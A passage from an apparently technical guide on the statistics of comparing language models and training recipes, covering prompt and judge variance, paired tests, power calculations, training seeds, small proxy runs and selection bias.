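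Sclar, Mizrahi, Romanou and their colleagues show that a published score, and sometimes a ranking, can depend on an arbitrary choice of prompt. Hua and colleagues show that eliciting and grading answers differently can remove most of that dependence when the prompts are ordinary paraphrases. Brittlebench found only small losses from paraphrasing, which fits this conclusion. Its losses from typos don't contradict the conclusion, because typos aren't ordinary paraphrases. But even a standard deviation of 1 point between prompts matters for small gains. If prompts affect two equally good models independently, a difference measured on one prompt must exceed about 2.8 points to be distinguished from prompt variation.

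For agents, the scaffold has the same role as the prompt. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models under six scaffolds. The scaffold's effect varied from model to model, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's published intervals do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When the intervals include variation between tasks and scaffolds, they overlap for every pair.

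### Extracting the answer

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, isolated the effect of answer extraction by saving one model's answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems and scoring the same text in three ways. Taking the last number in each answer gave 90.4%, taking the number after a required marker gave 87.9%, and searching for looser patterns gave 54.6%. The limit on answer length matters too. The model scored 51.6% with a limit of 256 tokens, which cut off 59% of answers, and 93.2% with a limit of 1,024 tokens. If recipe B makes a model wordier, a tight limit will make B look worse at mathematics.

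Extraction errors can reverse a ranking because models format their answers differently. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared pattern matching for 36 models with more reliable labels from a language model that agreed with human graders 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice evals, pattern matching scored the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model 23.8 points too low, while a 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 model's score was almost exactly right. The Qwen model fell 18 places in the ranking and the Gemma model rose six.

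Other extractors cause little trouble. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports a manual check of 160 responses that its improved extractor could not parse. Only two contained a valid answer, and the better extraction barely changed the rankings. The check required reading only ten responses per model, so any developer can do one.

### Choosing a judge

A language-model judge needs checking as well. In tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the reference labels on 98.6% of MMLU answers, while a 0.6-billion-parameter judge agreed on only 50.2%. Those judges had a correct answer to compare against. Judging whether a reply is safe is harder, because there may be no such answer.

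Messing had three judges rate 141 replies to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreement between judges about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. Differences between repeated ratings by the same judge accounted for less than 0.5%, so repeated judging would add little precision. Three judges give only a rough estimate of how much judges vary, though the judge-related share stayed between 68% and 83% whichever judge Messing left out.

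Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design costing 120 times as much would cut it by only about 5% more. Collecting more replies while keeping one judge makes the error bar misleading, because it narrows around that judge's value. Using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, Messing tested how often 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78% did.

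Averaging over judges does not remove a bias that they share. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), cues about prestige shifted language models' ratings by 12 to 13 points. If recipe B taught a model to mention famous institutions, a panel of such judges could agree that B was better just because of those mentions. Messing's calculation also leaves out any tendency of a judge to favour one tested model over another. Subtracting A's score from B's doesn't remove this part of the judge's error, so the developer has to measure it directly.

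### A procedure for comparing two models

1. Before scoring anything, write down the set of prompts the claim is meant to cover. Every prompt should state the task, ask for the same form of answer and leave enough room for it. Include typos only if the claim is about users who make them.
2. Draw several prompts at random from that set, ten if the budget allows, and give every one to both models with the same questions.
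3. Save the answers. Score them with a second extraction rule or at least two more judges, and check whether B's lead changes.
4. Have people grade a random sample of answers from both models without knowing which model wrote them. Include answers that the grader marked wrong.
5. Report B's lead on each prompt, along with the average lead, its standard deviation and the number of prompts drawn.

The four Qwen3 prompts are an example of the last step. The larger model's leads were +2.8, −6.5, +0.8 and +6.7 points, which average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 5.5. If the prompts are a random sample from a larger set, the standard error of the average is 5.5 / √4 = 2.8 points. For four prompts, Student's t distribution gives a multiplier of 3.18, so the 95% interval runs from about −8 to +10 points. The interval includes zero, so the data do not show which model would do better on average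 across other prompts of this kind.

A developer who can do only one run per model can draw a random prompt for each question and use it for both models. Mizrahi and colleagues used random draws of this kind to estimate the average performance of OpenAI's models. The result no longer depends on a single wording, but one run gives little information about how much scores vary between prompts.

Tuning the prompt for only one of the two models invalidates the comparison. Suppose A and B are equally good, and their scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, as Sclar's median implies. The best of ten normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the developer tries ten prompts on B, keeps the best and tests A on only one, B will lead by an average of 3.7 points (1.54 × 2.4), which is more than its lead on HumanEval.

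Tuning the prompt is legitimate when the product will use a fixed prompt, and Mizrahi and colleagues recommend comparing models at their best prompts in that case. Both models should get the same number of tuning attempts, and the final comparison should use questions that weren't used to choose the prompts.

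## Comparing two variants and planning how many runs are needed

Recipe B's model leads recipe A's by five problems out of 164, or 3 points. Each score has a standard error of 3.9 points. Both models answered the same problems, so an easy set raises both scores, and much of that luck cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other. The standard error of the difference is therefore smaller than the √(3.9² + 3.9²) = 5.5 points it would be if the models had answered separate sets of 164 problems, with independent errors.

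A paired comparison takes this into account by looking at the models' results problem by problem. Suppose they were as follows:

| | B solves it | B fails it |
|---|---|---|
| A solves it | 62 | 20 |
| A fails it | 25 | 57 |

Each problem scores +1 if only B solves it, −1 if only A does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is B's lead, (25 − 20) / 164 = 0.030. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, 45/164 − 0.030² = 0.273, so the standard error is √(0.273 / 164) = 0.041, or 4.1 points. The 95% interval for B's lead runs from −5 to +11 points. Neither the paired nor the unpaired analysis supports the claim that B is better.

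Miller gives an equivalent formula for readers who have only summary figures:

paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions (0.45 here). Miller asks developers to publish r, because without it an outsider has to fall back on the unpaired 5.5 points. If the questions come in groups, the clustered formula works on the differences just as it does on single scores.

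The sign test is a simpler check. It ignores the 119 problems on which the models did equally well and treats each of the other 45 as a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 20 would happen by chance 55% of the time. To be significant at the 5% level, B would have needed to win at least 30 of the 45.

A lead of five problems can never pass this test. Even if B won five problems and A won none, the result would be no more unusual than five fair coin tosses all landing the same way, which happens 6.25% of the time. The same result would be significant under the normal approximation, which puts the lead 2.3 standard errors from zero. Bowyer and colleagues warn against using that approximation on small question sets. In a paired comparison, the size that matters is the number of questions the models disagree on, which can be small even on a large eval.

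Many readers skip these calculations and check whether two error bars overlap on a chart. Arawjo points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026) that AI companies usually draw bars of one standard error, which cover the true value only about 68% of the time. If two such bars just touch, an unpaired test gives a p-value of 0.16 (the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no true difference). If two 95% intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.006. A paired test would give different p-values, so developers should publish an interval for the difference between the two variants.

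### A rule of thumb from 100,000 pairs of models

Wang calculated the paired standard error for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many evals, an approach Wang calls all-pairs comparison. On most evals, the error of the difference was close to the error of one model's own score:

SE(B − A) ≈ SE(A).

For recipe A, this gives 3.9 points, compared with 4.1 in the table above. Under the rule, B's score differs significantly from A's only if it lies outside A's 95% interval, and B's 53% lies inside it.

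Wang explains the pattern with a simple model. Suppose two language models have the same chance of success on each question. Differences in difficulty then cancel when one model's score is subtracted from the other's, leaving only generation noise. Wang also assumes that most questions are either nearly always solved or nearly always failed. If both language models average 50%, Wang's model gives each a generation variance of 1/8, and the two add up to 1/4, which is also the total variance of a single language model's score.

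The rule doesn't hold when models score near chance on a multiple-choice eval, because the error is then closer to the unpaired figure. Wang tested only evals that grade answers as right or wrong, and did not correct for grouped questions. The rule is useful for reading other people's results, but a developer who has the question-level scores should calculate the error directly.

Pairing and averaging remove different kinds of noise. Pairing removes the difficulty that both models share, but not generation noise, because each model samples its answers independently. Averaging several answers per question does the reverse. Wang's approximate figures for HumanEval show how much more the two achieve together:

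| Analysis | Standard error of the difference (points) | Smallest significant difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |

Wang also used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. With one answer per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5. In this comparison, the error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the error from generation, so 36 answers per task would cut the total error by about three quarters.

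To plan such a design, the developer has to estimate question variance and generation variance separately. An average of five answers still contains a fifth of the generation variance, which inflates the apparent question variance. When Wang left out the correction for this on MATH-500, the estimates of question variance were typically off by about 70%.

With enough answers, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. In one of Wang's examples, model A has a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly, and model B has a 61% chance. Enough sampling would show that B is better, but if each model gave its most frequent answer to each question, both would score 100%. Developers should therefore decide beforehand how large a gain has to be to matter.

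### Questions or seeds as the yardstick

Researchers disagree about which measure of noise a gain should be compared with. Madaan and colleagues argue that the spread between training seeds is better suited to comparing two data mixtures than the wider confidence interval around one model's score. Heineman and colleagues use the spread over a run's final checkpoints for similar decisions. Wang objects that both spreads, like training curves, are computed on the same questions every time and so leave out question-sampling noise.

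The two sides are answering different questions:

| What the developer wants to know | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Is this model B better than this model A at tasks of this kind? | Paired error across questions |
| Does recipe B tend to score higher than recipe A on this eval? | Spread across training seeds |
| Does recipe B tend to produce models that are better at tasks of this kind? | Both, with their variances added |

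Wang's own data show why the paired error is not enough for judging a recipe. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. If the question-level test accounted for all the variation, about 5% of these pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. Fewer pairs than expected did so on HellaSwag, but more did on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Madaan's measurements fit this pattern. On Natural Questions, the seed standard deviation was 0.60 points and the standard error from the questions was about 0.53, compared with 0.21 and 0.47 on HellaSwag. A developer who used only the question-level test on Natural Questions would sometimes conclude that a recipe was better when the difference came from the seed.

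Heineman and colleagues found that their signal-to-noise ratio explained 63% of the variation between benchmarks in decision accuracy, the share of pairs of datasets that small models rank in the same order as large ones. Because the small and large models answered the same questions, decision accuracy could not reveal errors caused by an unrepresentative set of questions. The result therefore supports using the ratio to predict scores on a benchmark, but not ability beyond it.

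The disagreement may matter less for ablations than for comparisons of unrelated models. The same questions are hard for two models trained with nearly identical recipes, so pairing removes most of the question variance, as in Wang's SWE-bench example. Pairing would remove less of that variance if the ablation added a data source that helps with only some kinds of problem.

### How many questions

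A developer can use the same quantities to plan an experiment. A result is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of repeated experiments to reach significance, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. The minimum detectable effect is therefore 2.80 standard errors, or 11.4 points for the paired comparison of A and B.

If B's true lead is 3 points, this experiment has about an 11% chance of detecting it. Only an observed lead of 8 points or more would count as significant, so a developer who detected B's lead would overestimate it by a factor of more than two and a half.

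Miller turns this into a formula for the number of questions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A² / K_A + σ_B² / K_B) / δ².

Here δ is the effect to detect, as a fraction, and ω² is the variance across questions of the true difference between the two models. σ_A² and σ_B² are their generation variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question.

In Miller's example, where generation variance is zero and ω² is 1/9, detecting a 3-point effect takes 969 independent questions. Miller suggests that new evals should have at least 1,000. In a second example, with 198 questions and a generation variance of 1/6 for each model, sampling ten answers per question instead of one cuts the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

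These figures use the wrong value of ω². Miller assumes that each model's question variance is 1/12 and that the correlation between the models is 0.5, which gives ω² = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12, not 1/9. The corrected figures are 727 questions in the first example, and 12.9 and 6.8 points in the second. Miller's published figures would be right if the correlation were one third.

The bigger limitation of the 969 figure is that it excludes generation noise. With one answer per problem, the total paired variance for A and B is 0.273, so detecting a 3-point lead would take about 2,400 problems, almost fifteen times as many as HumanEval has.

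### How many runs

If the questions are fixed and the noise comes from repeated runs, the number of runs needed for each variant is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ² ≈ 15.7 × (s / δ)²,

where s is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the effect, both in points. Bjarnason and colleagues used power analysis to work out how many runs of each coding agent an experiment needs for 80% power at the 5% level. The three columns use the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they found on SWE-bench Verified.

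| True improvement (points) | Runs if s = 0.7 | Runs if s = 1.5 | Runs if s = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Halving the effect to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. At the median spread, detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 runs of each agent, or a total of 36,000 attempts on the 500 tasks. A stricter significance level of 0.1% would raise this to 77 runs per agent. These run counts, and the spreads used to calculate them, don't include question-sampling noise.

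The formula also works for training runs if s is the spread between seeds. If s is 1.75 points, as measured for finished models on HumanEval, detecting a 3-point gain takes six training runs per recipe. If s is 4.4 points, as in the Greek fine-tuning runs, it takes 34. The smallest numbers in the table are too low, because the formula assumes that the developer knows s.

### Why to vary several things at once

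Repeated runs help less if they all share the same arbitrary choices. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, using five smaller machine-learning tasks, including image classification and two language tasks. They varied the initial weights, the order of the data, the split between training and test data, and the search for good hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Changing the data split caused the most variance in scores, and changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much.

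Suppose a developer trains k models that share some fixed choice, such as one learning rate. If that choice happens to suit the recipe, it raises all k scores together. The variance of their average is

V × (1/k + ρ × (k − 1)/k),

where V is the variance of one run and ρ is the correlation between runs that the shared choice creates. As k grows, the first term vanishes but the second approaches ρ × V. With ρ = 0.2, even a thousand runs give an average no more precise than five independent runs would.

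A developer who fixes fewer choices lowers ρ. In the experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues, 100 runs that varied only the initial weights were at best about as informative as two fully independent runs. Varying everything except the hyperparameter search made 100 runs as informative as between two and 100 independent ones, depending on the task. This took 21 hours of computing, while repeating the search for every run took 1,070. Adding variation makes each run a little less predictable, but it improves the estimate because the runs no longer share one lucky or unlucky choice.

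One simulation measured how often different rules for comparing two methods lead to wrong conclusions. An improvement counted as meaningful if the new method would beat the old one in at least 75% of pairs of runs. The first rule compared one run of each method and required a gain about as large as published improvements usually are. It accepted about 10% of useless changes and missed about 75% of meaningful ones. Averaging 50 runs but requiring the same gain missed about 90% of meaningful changes, because averaging reduced the noise while the threshold stayed the same. A test that adjusted to the measured noise accepted about 5% of useless changes and missed about 30% of meaningful ones.

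A developer would need to train each method 29 times to miss only 5% of such improvements. Most language-model developers can't afford that many runs, but the advice to vary several things at once applies equally to three.

### Combining all the sources

To plan a comparison, a developer divides each variance by the number of independent draws that average it out, then adds the results. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* recommends measuring the variances in a small pilot and using the sum to decide how to spend the budget. In its MMLU test, the pilot results supported adding questions first, then prompts once the questions ran out. For the same number of answers, asking each question three times in the same way gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as this approach.

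That test measured individual models' scores, where most of the variance comes from differences between questions. In a paired comparison of two similar models, much of that variance cancels, so sampling repeated answers can be more useful than adding questions.

The figures below are illustrative and plausible for HumanEval, but no single experiment measured them all. Each is a variance of the score difference between recipes A and B, in squared points, with each source of randomness drawn once.

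| Source | Variance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2.25 | A standard error of 1.5 points, the middle of Wang's range for paired and averaged results |
| Generation | 14.44 | Brings the total for questions and generation to about 4.1² |
| Training seeds | 2.42 | Two recipes, each with a seed standard deviation of 1.1 points |
| Prompts | 1.00 | Assumes that B's lead has a standard deviation of 1 point between prompts |

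With one seed, one prompt and one answer per question, the variances add up to 20.11. The standard error is 4.5 points, and a lead has to exceed 1.96 times that, or 8.8 points, to be significant. Further designs lower the threshold:

| Design for each recipe | Total variance | Threshold for significance (points) | Detectable with 80% power (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seed, one prompt, one answer per question | 20.1 | 8.8 | 12.6 |
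| One seed, one prompt, 15 answers per question | 6.6 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| The 15 answers spread over 3 seeds and 5 prompts | 4.2 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| The same, with four times as many questions | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

The third total, for example, is 2.25 + 14.44/15 + 2.42/3 + 1.00/5 = 4.2. In this design, each of a recipe's three models answers every question once under each of the five prompts. This requires no more answers than the second design, so the only large addition is training two more models per recipe. Sampling more answers from one model under one prompt, no matter how many, could not bring the threshold below 4.7 points.

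An observed 3-point lead is significant only in the last design, which needs 656 problems. Even with that design, a true 3-point lead would reach significance only about 61% of the time.

The calculation ignores interactions, such as a prompt that happens to suit the model from one seed. It also counts some variation twice, because models with different seeds solve different problems, and the paired differences between questions already include part of that effect. The double counting makes the thresholds slightly too high.

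### When there are only a few seeds

With only a few seeds, Student's t distribution again gives a larger multiplier than 1.96. If seeds were the only source of noise, the multiplier would be 2.78 for three training runs per recipe and 4.30 for two. With one run per recipe, the developer can't estimate seed variance and has to use an estimate from similar models.

The correction is smaller in the illustrative designs because the many questions give a good estimate of the rest of the variance. The Welch–Satterthwaite approximation, a standard way to combine well-measured and poorly measured variances, raises the third threshold from 4.0 to 4.1 points and the fourth from 2.6 to 2.8. The fourth rises more because seeds account for almost half of the remaining variance in that design.

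A developer can also pair the trainings by using the same seed for A and B in each pair. This can do harm when there are very few seeds, although Bouthillier and colleagues recommend it as harmless even when it may not help much. Three pairs give only three differences to analyse, which raises the multiplier from 2.78 to 4.30. Pairing then helps only if it cuts the standard error by more than a third, which requires a correlation of about 0.6 between the two recipes' scores across seeds. Using the same seed may not produce such a correlation when the recipes use different data.

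The choice of test also matters with so few runs. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, trained small image and text classifiers with three paired seeds. On a news-sorting task, one change to the training raised accuracy by an average of 1.0 point. An unpaired t-test gave a p-value of 0.003, but a sign-flip test gave 0.24. The sign-flip test calculates how often the average would be at least as far from zero as the one observed if each seed's difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. Three seeds allow only eight sign patterns, and at least two are always as extreme as the observed one, so the exact p-value can't be lower than 0.25.

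A test that no result can pass doesn't help to separate real gains from lucky ones, though Du regards this strictness as a useful guard against exaggerated claims. At least six paired seeds are needed to pass this test at the 5% level, because five seeds that all favour B give a p-value of 6.25%, just as five problems won by B alone did. Du nevertheless expects the method to detect moderate effects from five seeds upwards. The experiment can't show how often the t-test gives false alarms, because its no-change condition compared identical models with identical seeds, and every difference was exactly zero.

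## Choosing among many small training runs

A comparison can help a developer choose between recipes A and B for the next experiment without proving that one is better, as long as it picks the better recipe more often than a coin toss would. Suppose B's true lead equals one seed standard deviation, s. With one run of each recipe, the measured lead averages s and has a standard deviation of √2 × s. A scores higher only if chance lowers B's measured lead by more than s, or 0.71 standard deviations of the measured lead, which happens 24% of the time. The comparison therefore picks the better recipe about 76% of the time.

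| B's true lead | B wins, one run each | B wins, three runs each | B wins by a significant margin, one run each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × s | 64% | 73% | 5% |
| 1 × s | 76% | 89% | 11% |
| 2 × s | 92% | 99% | 29% |

Waiting for significance would waste most of this information. Suppose half of all proposed changes raise the score by s and the other half lower it by s. A developer who knew which changes were good would gain 0.5 × s per decision on average. One who always keeps the higher-scoring version gains 0.26 × s. One who adopts a change only after a significant improvement gains 0.05 × s, because most good changes never pass the test.

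This calculation assumes that good and bad changes are equally common. If most changes do harm, many apparent winners are bad changes that got lucky, and the developer should ask for a bigger lead. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a rule for this case. If the noise and the true effects are normally distributed, a change is worth adopting when its measured gain exceeds

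average harm of a proposed change × (variance of the noise / variance of the true effects).

HumanEval scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, so the noise in the gap between two single runs has a variance of 2 × 1.75² = 6.1. If changes lower the score by half a point on average and their true effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the threshold for adopting a change is a gain of 0.5 × 6.1 / 2.25 = 1.4 points. Statistical significance would require a gap of 4.9 points.

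Hu and Tang tested acceptance rules on language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. At each step the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of questions. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the model and task. Stricter rules still did no better over whole runs than keeping every apparent winner. With 16 questions, a rule calibrated on earlier runs gave final scores 2.1 points lower on average (standard error 1.1). Choosing on half of the questions and confirming on the other half gave final scores 1.6 points lower (standard error 1.2). Requiring a significant win lowered final scores by 7 and 12 points in two tests on a question-sorting task.

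Quick choices are riskier for the data mixture of a main training run, where a mistake is expensive to undo, than for an instruction that is easy to change back.

The same result is much weaker support for a public claim. Suppose half of developers' changes do nothing, half raise the score by s, and developers publish whenever B wins a single-run comparison. They would publish half of the useless changes and 76% of the useful ones, so 40% of the published improvements would be useless. If they published only significant wins, that share would fall to 19%, but the measured gain in each would be at least 2.77 × s, almost three times the true gain from a useful change. With 16 runs of each recipe, only about 3% of significant wins would be useless.

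### How often small runs predict large ones

A proxy run adds a risk beyond chance, because the recipe that suits a small model may not suit a large one. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often small runs lead to the wrong choice. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, on each of 25 text collections, with three seeds for each combination. The collections included well-known web corpora, mixtures of them and versions with different quality filters. The 1,050 models took about 820,000 GPU hours.

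The 25 collections form 300 pairs. In each pair, the winner is the collection whose billion-parameter models scored higher on average over three seeds and ten multiple-choice evals. Comparing the collections using 150-million-parameter models gives the same winner in about 80% of pairs (the decision accuracy), compared with 50% for guessing. These smaller models are also trained on proportionally less text, so each needs only about 2% of the compute of a billion-parameter model.

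That 80% is an average over easy and hard pairs. A developer who changes one data source is comparing two similar recipes and should expect a lower figure. On the other hand, some of the errors may come from noise in the large models' scores. For some collections, those scores had a standard deviation of up to 2 points across seeds, so even an average of three runs will put some close pairs in the wrong order.

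Evals differed enormously in how much compute a small run needed to give useful predictions. ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, gave useful predictions with a hundred-thousandth of the large run's compute. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gave almost none until the small run used nearly as much compute as the large one.

Some developers train models at several sizes and extend the trend to the target size. This could in principle reveal that one recipe will overtake another, which a ranking at a single size cannot. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of the method, and none led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the recipes at one size.

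Heineman and colleagues used the same models to find out why some evals predict better than others. Their signal-to-noise ratio has two parts:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation of a model's last checkpoints / average score.

If models trained on different data score between 30% and 40%, and the last checkpoints of one run have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the signal-to-noise ratio is 10 / 0.5 = 20. Across evals, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while signal or noise alone correlated only weakly. An eval with steady scores is still useless if it gives every recipe the same score. The signal depends only on the highest and lowest scores, though, so one very bad corpus can raise the ratio without making similar corpora easier to tell apart.

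Heineman and colleagues tested three ways to improve the ratio. One is to drop noisy parts of an eval. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the best ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points, and keeping six topics of AutoBencher, a machine-written eval, raised it by 5 points. They suggest that a low ratio may also indicate faulty questions, because 10 of the 20 MMLU subjects with the most labelling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, since about seven of MMLU's 57 subjects would be in both groups by chance.

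Averaging the last few checkpoints of every run, small and large, raised decision accuracy on a 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3% when models with 60 million weights were used to predict the billion-weight ones. Most individual evals changed by less than a point, and a few got slightly worse.

The largest gain came from a continuous metric called bits-per-byte. The scorer converts the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer into bits (a probability of 1/8 is 3 bits) and divides by the answer's length in bytes. With this metric, decision accuracy on the 30-task average rose from 77.0% to 83.7% for models with 150 million weights. On Minerva MATH, where small models solve almost nothing, it rose from 51% to 90%.

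Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy with the same metric at both sizes, so the 90% means that small models' bits-per-byte predicted large models' bits-per-byte, not how many problems the large models solve. Magnusson and colleagues tested that harder prediction, using the probability of the correct answer in the small models and accuracy in the large ones. The predictions were right about 80% of the time on two programming evals, including HumanEval, but were hardly better than guessing on two mathematics evals. When they scored the large models by probability too, the predictions on the mathematics evals were right more than 80% of the time. A developer who wants to predict how many mathematics problems a large model will solve can't yet rely on either metric at this scale.

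Newer metrics need even less compute. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ran small models on worked solutions written by an expert or a stronger model. They recorded, for example, how highly the small model ranked the solution's next token at each position, and gave more weight to informative positions such as rare tokens. With models of 4 to 90 million weights, these metrics ranked the 25 DataDecide collections as well as direct evaluation did, using roughly 10,000 times less compute.

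### A bias that extra seeds cannot remove

More seeds make a small experiment more precise, but they do not help if every run shares a setting that favours one recipe. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, the researchers trained a model with 125 million weights on DCLM, a filtered web corpus, and on a version from which they had removed more repeated text, using three seeds for each recipe. DCLM won on both prediction error and the average of five evals at one learning rate, but lost on both at a slightly higher one. Both rates were ordinary choices for a model of this size, and a developer who had tried only one would have seen consistent results across three seeds, with no sign that the winner depended on the learning rate.

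The researchers explain the reversal by looking at a single training step. A step with learning rate η lowers the error on test text by approximately

η × alignment − (η² / 2) × curvature.

Alignment measures how much moving in the direction that reduces error on the training text also reduces error on the test text. Curvature measures how quickly that benefit runs out as the step gets longer. Because curvature is multiplied by the square of the step size, η², it hardly matters for short steps but can determine the result for long ones.

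Suppose corpus 1 has an alignment of 1.0 and a curvature of 4, and corpus 2 has 0.9 and 2. At a learning rate of 0.05, the error falls by 0.045 with corpus 1 and by 0.0425 with corpus 2. At 0.2, it falls by 0.12 with corpus 1 and by 0.14 with corpus 2. The order changes at 0.1. (These numbers are only for illustration, and real learning rates are far smaller.)

A developer could avoid the problem by tuning the learning rate separately for each recipe, as the team that trains the final model normally does, but that multiplies the number of runs. The researchers instead propose training every proxy model at a learning rate 10 to 100 times below the usual one, so that alignment determines their ranking. The resulting models are poor, but the developer only needs the ranking.

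The researchers tested this on 23 data recipes, with target models of up to 1 billion weights. For each recipe, they searched for the target model's best learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small). The project took more than 20,000 training runs. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 at usual learning rates, but at tiny learning rates it was above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model.

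The paper also criticises DataDecide for using the same settings for all 25 collections at each size. If the settings at 1 billion weights suited some collections better than others, the 80% figure partly measures agreement between two sets of biased results. The tuned targets are a fairer test of what a recipe can achieve.

Neither study shows what happens beyond 1 billion weights, and Reflection AI's Beam is about 500 times that size. The researchers prove that tiny learning rates preserve the ranking of datasets as models get wider, but only for random-feature models, simplified networks in which training adjusts just the last layer. At a tiny learning rate, the ranking mostly reflects how similar the training text is to the test text, so a source that helps only after long training, such as difficult mathematics, might look worse than it is. The experiments also showed each model its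 data only once, so they don't cover recipes that repeat a small, high-quality source. For important choices, a developer can run the two leading recipes at two learning rates and at a second, larger size. If the order changes, running more seeds at the original setting will not show which recipe is better at scale.

### The best of ten

Developers often compare many variants at once, and the winner's score is then too high on average, even if every measurement is unbiased. With a seed spread of 1.75 points, the best of ten equally good variants appears 2.7 points (1.54 × 1.75) better than the typical one, by the same calculation as for the best of ten prompts. The apparent gain grows with the number of variants, though more and more slowly:

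| Equally good variants tried | Average lead of the best over their mean (points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 27 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 4.4 |

Picking the winner is still sensible if the variants really differ. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, measured scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1.75²) = 2.0 points, and the best of ten appears 3.1 points above the mean. On average, the real share of this lead is the true variance divided by the total variance, 1 / 4.06, or about a quarter. The developer therefore gains about 0.8 points by choosing the winner, but would be wrong to report a gain of 3.1. Hu and Tang point out that animal breeders use the same formula to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will inherit.

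Running many significance tests creates the same problem. If a developer compares ten useless variants with one baseline run, the chance that at least one beats it by a significant margin is about 14%, against 2.5% for a single variant. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so ten comparisons at 5% are each tested at 0.5%. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It tests the smallest p-value at 5% divided by ten, the next at 5% divided by nine, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that isn't significant. The count has to include every comparison that could have been reported as the main result, so ten variants on six evals make 60 comparisons.

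When each variant has only one run, correcting for multiple comparisons leaves little chance of detecting a modest gain. For ten comparisons, Bonferroni raises the HumanEval threshold from 4.9 to 6.9 points, and a variant with a true gain of 3 points would pass it only about 5% of the time. A more efficient approach is to use the first round only to choose a candidate. The developer then trains that candidate and the baseline on six new seeds each and excludes the original runs from the analysis. This leaves a single comparison, which needs no correction and has about an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 3 points. The two rounds take 23 training runs in total, while running the baseline and all ten variants six times each would take 66.

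### Fresh questions as well as fresh seeds

If all ten variants answered the same 164 problems, the winner may just happen to suit those problems, and its advantage could persist under every seed.

Hu and Tang measured how large this effect can become when a program reuses a small question set many times. They compared each final score on the questions used for selection with accuracy on 600 others. The selection score was too high by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions, depending on the task, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. In one test, a more recent model started from instructions that were already good. With 16 selection questions, the first four runs on each of two tasks showed average gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on those questions, while accuracy on the others changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

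Hu and Tang removed the bias, on average, by scoring the first and last instructions on 64 questions that had played no part in selection. The typical error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is sampling noise, and measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

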